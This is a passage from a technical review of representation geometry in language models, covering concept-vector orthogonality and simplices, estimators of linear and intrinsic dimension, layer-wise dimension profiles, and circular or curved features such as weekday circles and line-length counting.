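Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In general, k points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others, which has at most k − 2 dimensions. When k is small, a random point in a 2,048-dimensional space has essentially no chance of lying there. Random vectors of equal length in such a space are also nearly orthogonal, so the distances between them are all about √2 times that length, and the simplex is nearly regular.

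Finding a triangle or tetrahedron therefore isn't evidence that the shape is meaningful. Even with too many categories to form a simplex in the available dimensions, each category would usually still be a corner of the categories' convex hull. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem that a random point would fall inside the hull only if there were an astronomical number of categories.

### The reply

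Kiho Park replied in a comment that the emotion plot contained no estimate of the joy vector, so it couldn't show how joy and sadness are related. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68, far from orthogonal. The theory doesn't predict orthogonality here, because neither emotion is a kind of the other.

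The cosine of 0.22 is still positive, whereas the critics expected a negative value. They argued that a transformation that makes opposites look orthogonal would prevent steering in both directions. But opposites often fit the same contexts (both "joy" and "sadness" can follow "she was filled with"), so their vectors can share a component. A researcher can still steer both ways along the difference between the two vectors.

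Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised version of the paper. The current version contains the controls he described. One control pairs each concept with a randomly chosen parent, and the cosine between the parent vector and the difference (child minus parent) is then far from 0. This rules out the simplest objection, that everything in a high-dimensional space is orthogonal. If two vectors x and y are orthogonal and have equal lengths, the cosine between y and x − y is −1/√2 ≈ −0.71, so high dimension alone would not make the difference between a child and its parent orthogonal to the parent.

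### Nested word sets

The shuffled unembeddings weakened the original claim more. Shuffling keeps the word sets nested, so a shuffled child might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", while its parent contains those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The difference between child and parent was still orthogonal to the parent.

Park and colleagues explain this by treating each vector as an average of tokens. Suppose the whitened tokens have squared length d and are orthogonal to one another. If the child has n tokens and the parent has those n among its N, then

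child · parent = n × d / (nN) = d/N

‖parent‖² = N × d / N² = d/N

Parent · child equals parent · parent, so parent · (child − parent) = 0. The six-token example is an instance of this calculation. The critics were right on this point, because estimating vectors from nested sets of words produces the orthogonality even without any semantic structure.

To remove the effect of nesting, Park and colleagues independently selected 70 percent of each concept's tokens, so the child's tokens were no longer all among the parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 for the real vectors and fell clearly below 0 for the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues describe a value of −0.2 as highly non-trivial in so many dimensions. The algebra of averages gives roughly that value for random tokens, with −0.24 when the parent has twice as many tokens as the child and −0.14 when it has five times as many.

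Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects semantic hierarchy. The control shows that the real vectors differ from shuffled ones, but this could be because real words in a category share a component, so two partial samples of them have similar averages. Suppose someone invented a parent by pooling five unrelated real categories of 30 words each, with an average cosine of 0.1 between words in the same category and 0 between categories. With independent 70 percent samples, the expected cosine would be about −0.05, compared with −0.14 for shuffled words, so an invented parent could come close to passing. A better control would keep the real categories but shuffle which parent each belongs to.

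The similarity between siblings is stronger evidence of hierarchy. In the real model, concepts that are close in WordNet, such as mammal and bird, had similar vectors. After shuffling, parents and children still had similar vectors because they shared words, but siblings became nearly orthogonal. Neither whitening nor nesting explains the similarity between real siblings, so this result survives the critique, as does the test on held-out words. Golechha and colleagues nevertheless presented their original conclusion at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, after the revision. Their abstract calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", which is too strong for the orthogonality result because it also depends on nested word sets.

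The simplex claim has weaker support. Park replied that the paper's contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which the simplices and other polytopes follow. This is a fair account of the mathematics, but the paper's abstract also lists simplices among the results validated on Gemma, and Choe, Veitch and colleagues presented polytopes as one of three main results in their 2025 conference talk. The theory makes the testable prediction that tokens should concentrate at the corners, though Park acknowledged that they are slightly dispersed in practice. The plots used to show this also include the words that defined the vectors, so they can't distinguish real categories from nonsense ones.

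### Word statistics and later work

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the structure that survives. Words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence statistics, should therefore also arrange words hierarchically.

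In a simple example, the vectors for bird, fish, flower and tree have length one. The dot product is 0.5 within the animal pair and within the plant pair, and 0.2 between an animal and a plant. The dot-product matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first eigenvector gives all four words the same sign, and the second separates animals from plants. The last two can be chosen to separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Nava and Wyart prove that this order from coarse to fine holds for regular trees if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. They confirm it in word2vec and report the same pattern in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

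This supports the view that the hierarchy is real but weakens the original explanation. Park and colleagues derived orthogonality from what a concept vector should do when added to the stream. Nava and Wyart explain it using only pairwise word statistics, and they expect it to be approximate.

Other follow-ups use or extend the idea without settling the dispute. Park and colleagues had suggested that sparse autoencoders would separate concepts more easily if they stored "animal" and "mammal − animal" instead of overlapping vectors for "animal" and "mammal". Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built a hierarchy into the autoencoder and report better reconstruction. Their result suggests that the hierarchy is useful, but doesn't test whether it is orthogonal.

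The whitening step works only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses this question with a different method, which also covers multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player".

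## Measuring how many dimensions activations occupy

The amount of interference between features depends on how many dimensions they occupy, which can be far fewer than the width of the residual stream. "Dimension" can mean the linear dimension, which is the number of perpendicular directions needed to hold most of the variance, or the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set of points locally. A circle has a linear dimension of two but an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates a point on it. The gap is wider in the modular addition network, which places numbers on a curve that circles at five frequencies. That curve has a linear dimension of ten, but its intrinsic dimension is still one.

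### Counting linear directions

The usual linear measures start from the eigenvalues λ1, λ2, … of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. A variance-threshold count is the smallest number of components that together explain a chosen share of the variance, often 90 percent. Two smoother measures use each component's share of the total, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ1 + λ2 + …):

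effective rank = exp(−(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …))

participation ratio = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …) = 1 / (p1² + p2² + …)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both formulas give D. When the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the participation ratio is the lower of the two, because squaring gives the largest eigenvalues more weight.

| Eigenvalues | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
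|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 1s | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| One 10 and ten 1s | 1 | 9 | 6.3 | 3.6 |

The second set of eigenvalues covers one more dimension than the first, but its participation ratio is 3.6 instead of 10. Massive activations lower the participation ratio in the same way, but by more. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates, a single coordinate with a value of 1,000 at the first token lowers the ratio to about 2. Leaving out that token raises it to about 96, but this number mostly reflects how few tokens there are.

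### Too few samples

The denominator of the participation ratio equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. For isotropic data with variance 1, the d diagonal entries contribute d, and the other entries should be zero. When we estimate them from n samples, however, each has a variance of about 1/n, and together their squares add about d²/n. The numerator stays close to d², so

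measured participation ratio ≈ d² / (d + d²/n) = nd / (n + d)

With 500 samples in 4,096 dimensions, this gives 446. Even 5,000 samples give only about 2,250.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general law for P inputs and Q recorded neurons:

1 / measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / true

The Q term matters for brain recordings, which cover only a sample of the neurons. It drops out for language models because researchers can record every coordinate. To keep the error to 10 percent, the number of inputs must then be about nine times the true participation ratio. The law assumes that the activations have similar lengths and that all the quantities are large.

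Solving the law for the true value works poorly when there are few samples, because a small change in the measured value changes the result a lot. With 500 inputs, a measured value of 440 implies a true value of 3,667, while 450 implies 4,500. Chun and colleagues instead correct the numerator and denominator separately. For centred data, the denominator is the average squared dot product of two independent activations. The usual calculation also pairs each activation with itself, which inflates the average, so the corrected one uses only pairs of different activations. In a synthetic test with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, whereas the law predicts an uncorrected value of about 29 for 200 inputs and 100 neurons.

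They also applied the correction to Llama 3, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were far too low but had the right overall shape, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Uncorrected comparisons between layers can therefore be informative if every layer has the same number of samples. Comparisons between datasets of different sizes are less reliable, because two datasets with a true participation ratio of 50 would have uncorrected values of about 25 with 50 samples and 45 with 500.

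### Two nearest neighbours

Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points. Let r1 and r2 be the distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours, and suppose that the density of points is constant out to r2. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the chance that the first neighbour lies within r2/m is m^(−d). For the ratio μ = r2/r1, this means

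probability that μ exceeds m = m^(−d)

The density has cancelled out. The logarithm of μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is the inverse of the average logarithm:

d̂ = N / (ln μ1 + ln μ2 + … + ln μN)

Ratios of 1.05, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 give an estimate of 4 / 0.589 = 6.8 dimensions. The median ratio μ is also enough for an estimate, ln 2 / ln μ, which follows from a formula in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). The median should be 1.072 in 10 dimensions and 1.007 in 100, so small errors in the distances matter more as the dimension grows.

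Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced this estimator, called TwoNN, in a slightly different form in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). They plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the share of points with a ratio no larger than μ, and fit a straight line through the origin whose slope is the dimension. With 2,500 points, they got 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube without edges and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. A 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme values gave only 6.05. Dropping the largest 10 percent of ratios raised this to 22.16 and barely changed the other two. The same trimming would inflate the estimate from the formula for d̂ by about a third, because that formula doesn't correct for the missing large logarithms.

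### Scale, noise and duplicates

A TwoNN estimate depends on the number of points, because neighbours are closer together in larger samples. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2. In larger samples, the noise made up more of the distance between neighbours, so the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes where it stays constant.

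*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended TwoNN to more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th. The resulting estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise than TwoNN and can examine several scales without discarding data. One can also compute a corrected participation ratio within small neighbourhoods. Chun and colleagues found that, on noisy synthetic data, this ratio approached the true local dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank, while TwoNN's estimate was far too high.

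Near-duplicates lower the estimated dimension, unlike noise, which raises it. Suppose 100 points have an estimated dimension of 20, so the logarithms of their ratios add up to 5. If two of the points are almost identical and each has a ratio of 1,000, those two add nearly 14 to the sum, and the estimate falls to 5.3. For exact duplicates, r1 is zero and the ratio is undefined. Text produces many exact duplicates. For example, in a model that adds no position vectors to its embeddings, all texts that end in the same token have the same last vector at the embedding layer.

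In high dimensions, the assumption of constant density fails because even the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the other points. For 10,000 points from an isotropic normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, TwoNN should give an estimate of only about 400. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension, both for TwoNN and for a maximum-likelihood estimator that uses more neighbours. Papers often call their estimates lower bounds for this reason, but that doesn't justify comparing layers, since the bias may differ between them.

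### Profiles across layers

The early evidence on large transformers came mostly from protein and image models. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, averaged the activations over each sequence and applied TwoNN. In three protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to a plateau of 5 to 7, and rose again at the end. In three image models, it peaked at about 25, 28 and 32. The layers just after the peak were best at placing related proteins, or images of the same kind of object, close together. In preliminary results on language, the estimated dimension had three peaks across the layers of Llama 2 70B, and sentences with the same sentiment were closest together at the first minimum.

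Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the activations at the last token of 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, and applied Gride to groups of 10,000. The estimated dimensions were in the tens, compared with a width of 4,096. The estimates peaked between about layer 6 and layer 20 of 32 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT-6.7B. Shuffling the words lowered the peak considerably. In Pythia, the peak grew during training.

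Probes for syntax and meaning approached their best accuracy within the peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues had found the most meaningful representations in the valley after it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of this disagreement, because their own study used the last token and trained probes, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and compared neighbours. Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the layer where the peak began and the prediction error. They calculated this from 15 combinations of model and text, with only five models, so it is weak evidence of a general rule.

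Later studies have reproduced the middle peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used TwoNN on 100-word Wikipedia sequences and found the peak in every model it tested, along with a second, late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

Studies disagree about whether the height of the peak depends on the model's size. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. But Valeriani and colleagues found higher peaks in larger models, and so did Cheng and colleagues when they compared Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The models in the 2026 paper may cover too narrow a range of sizes to show the trend. The choice of estimator also matters at layer 0, where the same paper found that the maximum-likelihood estimate was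 inflated, though it agreed with TwoNN at the other layers.

### Repeated final words

A difference in dimension between two sets of activations can come from how often words repeat. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared texts ending in nouns with texts ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, activations for the noun texts had the higher dimension in nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When both samples had 25 words with 400 texts each, activations for the preposition texts had the higher dimension.

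Activations for the same final word tend to form a cluster. If each word ends m texts and the estimator looks as far as the k-th neighbour, all k neighbours can belong to the same cluster only when m is larger than k. The estimate then measures how one word varies with its context. When m is much smaller than k, it measures how different words are arranged. With N texts in total, the switch begins at

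number of different words = N / k

For 10,000 texts and k = 128, that is 78 words. The unmatched comparison had about 4 texts per noun and 230 per preposition, so it compared the arrangement of many nouns with the variation within single prepositions.

Osman and colleagues confirmed the formula in eight models by varying the number of nouns from 1 to 10,000. Adding nouns lowered the dimension below the switch and raised it above the switch. The middle peak appeared on both sides, so word repetition is unlikely to have caused it. Near the switch, a sharp second peak also appeared in the late layers, where the clusters begin to mix. Osman and colleagues consider this second peak an artefact. A similar effect might explain some of the late peaks in other studies, but this would need a separate test because word counts vary widely in ordinary text.

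### Whether the true dimension can rise

Schulte and Rügamer make a more basic objection to these profiles. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a surface into a curve but not the reverse, so the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next. Yet almost every study finds that the estimates rise in early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias.

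The theorem covers a layer's whole output, which is what researchers usually measure in image classifiers. It applies less directly to the last token of a text, because attention copies information from earlier positions and the last token's vector can gain dimensions that were already present elsewhere in the sequence. That vector depends on one token at the embedding layer and can depend on all twenty tokens a few layers later.

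Their other argument is specific to language. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of a given length, so the possible activations in every layer are isolated points, which have dimension zero. This is correct, but it applies only in the limit of infinitely small distances. Facco and colleagues had already called that limit irrelevant in practice, because a molecule can move slightly in many directions and only a few of them matter. A Lipschitz map can raise the dimension measured at a fixed scale. Suppose points lie about 0.01 apart along a line, with sideways noise of 0.001. They look one-dimensional, but a layer that stretches the sideways direction by a factor of 100 makes them look two-dimensional.

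Schulte and Rügamer also used 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models to investigate what the estimates do measure. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1. For example, if distances of 10 and 12 become 20 and 22, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and the TwoNN estimate rises from 5.5 to 10.5. Average cosine similarity barely changed between layers, so it can't explain the pattern. The entropy of the eigenvalues, which is essentially the logarithm of the effective rank, rose and fell roughly with the dimension estimates.

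There is a mathematical reason to expect this. For normally distributed data, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation, relative to its mean, of

√(2 / participation ratio)

When variance spreads over more directions, distances between points become more similar, so the ratio of each point's second-nearest to nearest neighbour distance moves towards 1 and TwoNN gives a higher estimate of intrinsic dimension. A rise in that estimate can therefore come entirely from a change in the covariance eigenvalues.

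Direct linear measurements support this reading. One is the Llama 3 profile that Chun and colleagues found. Another comes from *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026), which counts principal components, despite the word "intrinsic" in its title. It finds that activations inside the feed-forward blocks generally need more components in the middle layers, with OLMo-2-7B the exception among its six models. The profiles hardly depended on the text. Their correlation was at least 0.94 between any two datasets, including one in Chinese.

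Intrinsic and linear dimension don't always change together, though. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) followed activations during reasoning and found an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 in every subject and model size, while the linear dimension varied widely. The constant value might be a property of reasoning, but an estimator that responds weakly to large differences could also produce it.

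### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

Reporting a single intrinsic dimension relies on the manifold hypothesis, which is the assumption that the data lie near a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of local coordinates everywhere. A line attached to a sheet of paper violates this assumption, because points on the line need one coordinate, points on the sheet need two, and neither number works where they meet. TwoNN would still return a single value between 1 and 2 for data like this.

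*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests the hypothesis at each token in the embedding table and lists tokens that fail the test in several models, including Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. These tokens include "Georgia", "Vladimir" and "reckless", and many of them can only occur at the start of a word. However, in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 32 would have an uncorrected p-value below 0.001 by chance.

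Even one genuine violation would mean that the table as a whole isn't a smooth manifold, but the rest of the table could still have local structure. It also wouldn't settle whether activations in later layers form a smooth manifold, since each token's vector there varies with context. An average dimension is still a usable summary in such cases, but it doesn't give the number of coordinates at every point.

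### What to report with an estimate

Readers can judge an estimate of dimension only if the paper gives enough detail about how it was made:

- The number of samples, how many of them are distinct, and how often each final token occurs. Repeating the estimate on half the samples shows whether it has settled.
- Whether the mean was subtracted. In the earlier example where the mean activation made up 1,600 of an average squared norm of 2,500, a participation ratio computed without centring can't exceed 2.4. TwoNN doesn't change, because it depends only on differences between points.
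- The treatment of the first token, massive coordinates and duplicates.
- At least one linear and one local estimate, with the neighbourhood size for the second. The participation ratio should include the correction for sample size.
- The result of the same code on synthetic data with a known dimension and the same number of samples, width and noise.

Running TwoNN on points drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations provides a useful comparison. If TwoNN gives the same value for both, that value is not evidence that the activations lie on a curved surface, however small it is compared with the width.

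## How many dimensions one concept needs

A single concept might need one direction, a plane, or a curve that bends through several dimensions. The dimension of a whole set of activations doesn't show how many dimensions one concept uses. Researchers have several tests for this, which can give different results even on simple data.

### One helix, several counts

Suppose a model stores the numbers 0 to 99 on a helix, with the number n at

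(10 cos(36n°), 10 sin(36n°), n/10)

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate. The first two coordinates go around a circle once every ten numbers, so they give the last digit. The third, the height, gives the approximate size. Suppose also that later layers read only the last digit.

| Test | Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict n by linear regression | Height alone gives an R² of 0.995 | 1 |
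| Identify n exactly | 20% accuracy from height alone, 99% from all three coordinates | 3 |
| Erase directions until linear regression fails | Without height, R² is below 0.01 | 1 |
| Erase directions until no classifier can read the last digit | Height and both circle coordinates have to go | 3 |
| Change the model's output | Only the position on the circle matters | 2 |
| Explain 90% of the variance | The circle explains 92% | 2 |
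| Locate a point on the curve | One number is enough | 1 |

The number of dimensions a concept appears to need depends on the test. A regression needs only enough dimensions to capture a trend in the concept's values, while a classifier needs enough to distinguish every value. An intervention detects only the dimensions that later layers use. A claim that a concept "is two-dimensional" is therefore incomplete without the test used.

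Held-out prediction can distinguish a shared plane from a set of unrelated directions. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, any three determine the plane and the other four lie in it. If the days form a regular simplex, the best approximation to a missing day from the other six is their average, which contains nothing specific to that day. *MAxBench* (2026) applies a held-out test to concept subspaces. For each method and concept, it chooses the rank with the highest average score and counts how many unseen instances of the concept the subspace recovers. The best rank can therefore depend on the method as well as the concept.

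### Features that cannot be split

A plane might contain one two-dimensional feature or two separate one-dimensional features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that either are statistically independent or form a mixture in which b is zero for some of the points. Latitude and longitude could be independent, and separate directions for each breed of dog could form a mixture. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible. For points spread evenly around a circle, the cosine and sine are uncorrelated but not independent, because knowing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine.

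Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information is zero for independent variables. Their mixture index is the largest share of points f that fit in a thin band:

|v · f + c| < 0.1 × root mean square of (v · f + c)

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Seven exact points would always count as a mixture under the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

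To find such features, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity. An autoencoder penalized for each active direction tends to cover a circle with many overlapping directions, which should therefore end up in one group. The researchers then reconstructed activations using one group at a time and computed both indices on pairs of neighbouring principal components. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. With a different way of combining the indices, the months ranked 105th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured how strong the feature was, so the full shape is closer to a cone, which needs three dimensions.

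### Moving a point around the circle

Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations at the day or month token to a unit circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts.

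In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so two dimensions were enough to specify the day on these prompts. The intervention usually had a larger effect than swapping all five components, but that swap left the rest of the original activation in place, which could still indicate the original day. At other positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

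At layer 8 of Mistral, the sparse autoencoder's plane was slightly less effective than the fitted plane, with an average logit difference of −2.01 compared with −2.58 (lower is better). But at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane reached −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

A circle can exist without helping the model do arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about as many as it would get right by guessing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites evidence that Llama answers calendar questions using base-10 addition. The circle may supply the starting day while other parts of the model do the addition.

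### How rare such shapes are

Few of the groups looked as clear as the calendar circles. Engels and colleagues inspected plots of 500 GPT-2 groups and noted about a dozen with possible structure, including one for amounts of money and one for "left" and "right". Among about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, only the days and months clearly looked interesting. They could not tell whether other shapes were rare, needed more than two dimensions, or were there but their method had missed them.

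Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that such structure is probably common. Researchers may have found only the easiest cases, because circles fit in a flat plot and people already knew to look for them from earlier work on modular addition. The post also emphasises that the order of the days is more surprising than high cosines or a shared subspace would be. Ignoring the starting point and direction, seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders and twelve months in about 20 million, so calendar order is unlikely to be a coincidence. This is good evidence for the two circles, but little evidence about how many other shapes exist.

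### Circles from word statistics

A model may learn to arrange the months in a circle simply because nearby months occur in similar contexts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models.

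For example, suppose each of the four seasons has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The first eigenvector is constant, so centring removes it. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which place the seasons in order around a circle. The plane they span contains 89 percent of the remaining variance.

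The arrangement persisted at moderate embedding sizes even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words. For example, "snow" might still reveal which months are close in the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of months and the circle of fifths for musical chords. A circle that follows from word statistics can be useful to the model, but finding the circle doesn't show that the model uses it.

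### Seven points or a continuous ring

Researchers often draw a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, but it isn't clear whether the points on the curve between those averages mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that moving along a fitted weekday curve at a late layer changed the output smoothly.

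Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the same kind of curve at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also measured how much a small change at layer 2 altered the residual stream at layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, centred on the days and extending inwards and outwards like spokes. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around naturally occurring activations, so this suggests seven separate states, though the researchers caution that the causes of low sensitivity are not well understood. Part of the pattern also came from the logits of the weekday names.

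Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the curve, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When a prompt made two days equally likely, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of settling between the two.

In natural text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 ring radii from their average. But most of this scatter arose because the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average over the seven days in each context, the scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii and seven clusters remained.

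The weekday plane still identifies the day, but the evidence favours seven regions over a continuous coordinate. This may not apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or colour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B along such quantities at layer 19. It keeps enough principal components to explain 90 percent of the variance and moves between the averages of neighbouring bins. The number of components kept depends on how the activations vary and, as with the helix, can differ from the number the model uses.

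### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the space left with the length of the next word. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

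A linear regression after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which would be a typical error of about 5 characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. A classifier with a separate output for each count also had an error of 5, so comparing accuracy did not suggest that the count needed more than one direction. But the average activations for the 150 counts lay on a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to explain 95 percent of their variance. Ten learned features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, approximated the same curve. Depending on the method, the character count was therefore described with one direction, six components or ten features.

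Removing the leading components at one early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not. Random subspaces are a weak control, as with Nadaf's speaker subspaces, but the difference in effect between line breaks and other tokens is good evidence that the subspace spanned by the leading components is specific to the task.

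The researchers also edited the model's representation of the count. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

### Why the curve bends

A single direction would have to fit 150 counts between a short vector and a very long one, and normalisation would squeeze the long ones together. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making any vector much longer. It also makes comparison possible. If the count i and the line width k were each stored along one direction, an attention score would multiply them, and the product would keep rising as either grew. On a circle, a head can rotate the count before comparing it:

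score = cos(w(i + m − k))

Here w sets the angle per character, and the score is highest when the line has m characters left. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. The query-key matrix turns one curve to line up with the other at a small offset. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but other heads in the layer had different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separated the two cases. Each head's output was nearly one-dimensional. The sum formed a curve in a plane that contained 92 percent of the variance.

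A plain circle distinguishes nearby counts poorly because a cosine changes slowly near its peak. Adding a second wave at twice the frequency, and a constant, gives a five-dimensional curve on which two points at an angle θ have the cosine similarity

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

At 36 degrees the similarity is 0.65, compared with 0.81 on the circle. It falls to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at 108 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Engineers call this rebound "ringing". It results from fitting sharp distinctions into few dimensions, and it appeared in the cosines between the average activations, the probes and the learned features. Softmax largely suppresses the small unwanted peaks in the attention scores. A matrix can still slide this curve along itself by rotating each wave through its own angle.

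Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If they were stored as (i, 0) and (0, j), the dot product of their sum with (1, −1) would be i − j, which is negative when the word doesn't fit. A separating plane in three dimensions ranked a random position that needed a line break above a random one that didn't 91 percent of the time.

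Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism using only probes and interventions. They made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They then used the learned features to work out which quantities to test.

### A set of vectors without one dimension

Some proposed structures have no single number of dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) studies activations that make a model likely to produce particular words now or later. For each layer, the paper averages the Jacobian from that layer to the final stream over many contexts to get a matrix J. Each row of W_U J is a vector for one vocabulary token.

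There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors may span the whole residual stream. The paper defines its "J-space" more narrowly, as the set of all sums of at most k of these vectors with non-negative weights. For example, the three coordinate directions in three-dimensional space span the whole space, but k = 1 gives only three rays and k = 2 gives only three quarter-planes. Each piece of the J-space has at most k dimensions, but the paper calls the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and varies it. According to Anthropic, suppressing these representations left fluent text and simple recall intact but harmed more complex reasoning. This suggests that the J-space plays a role in reasoning, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions the J-space has.

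### Curves that PCA makes from random walks

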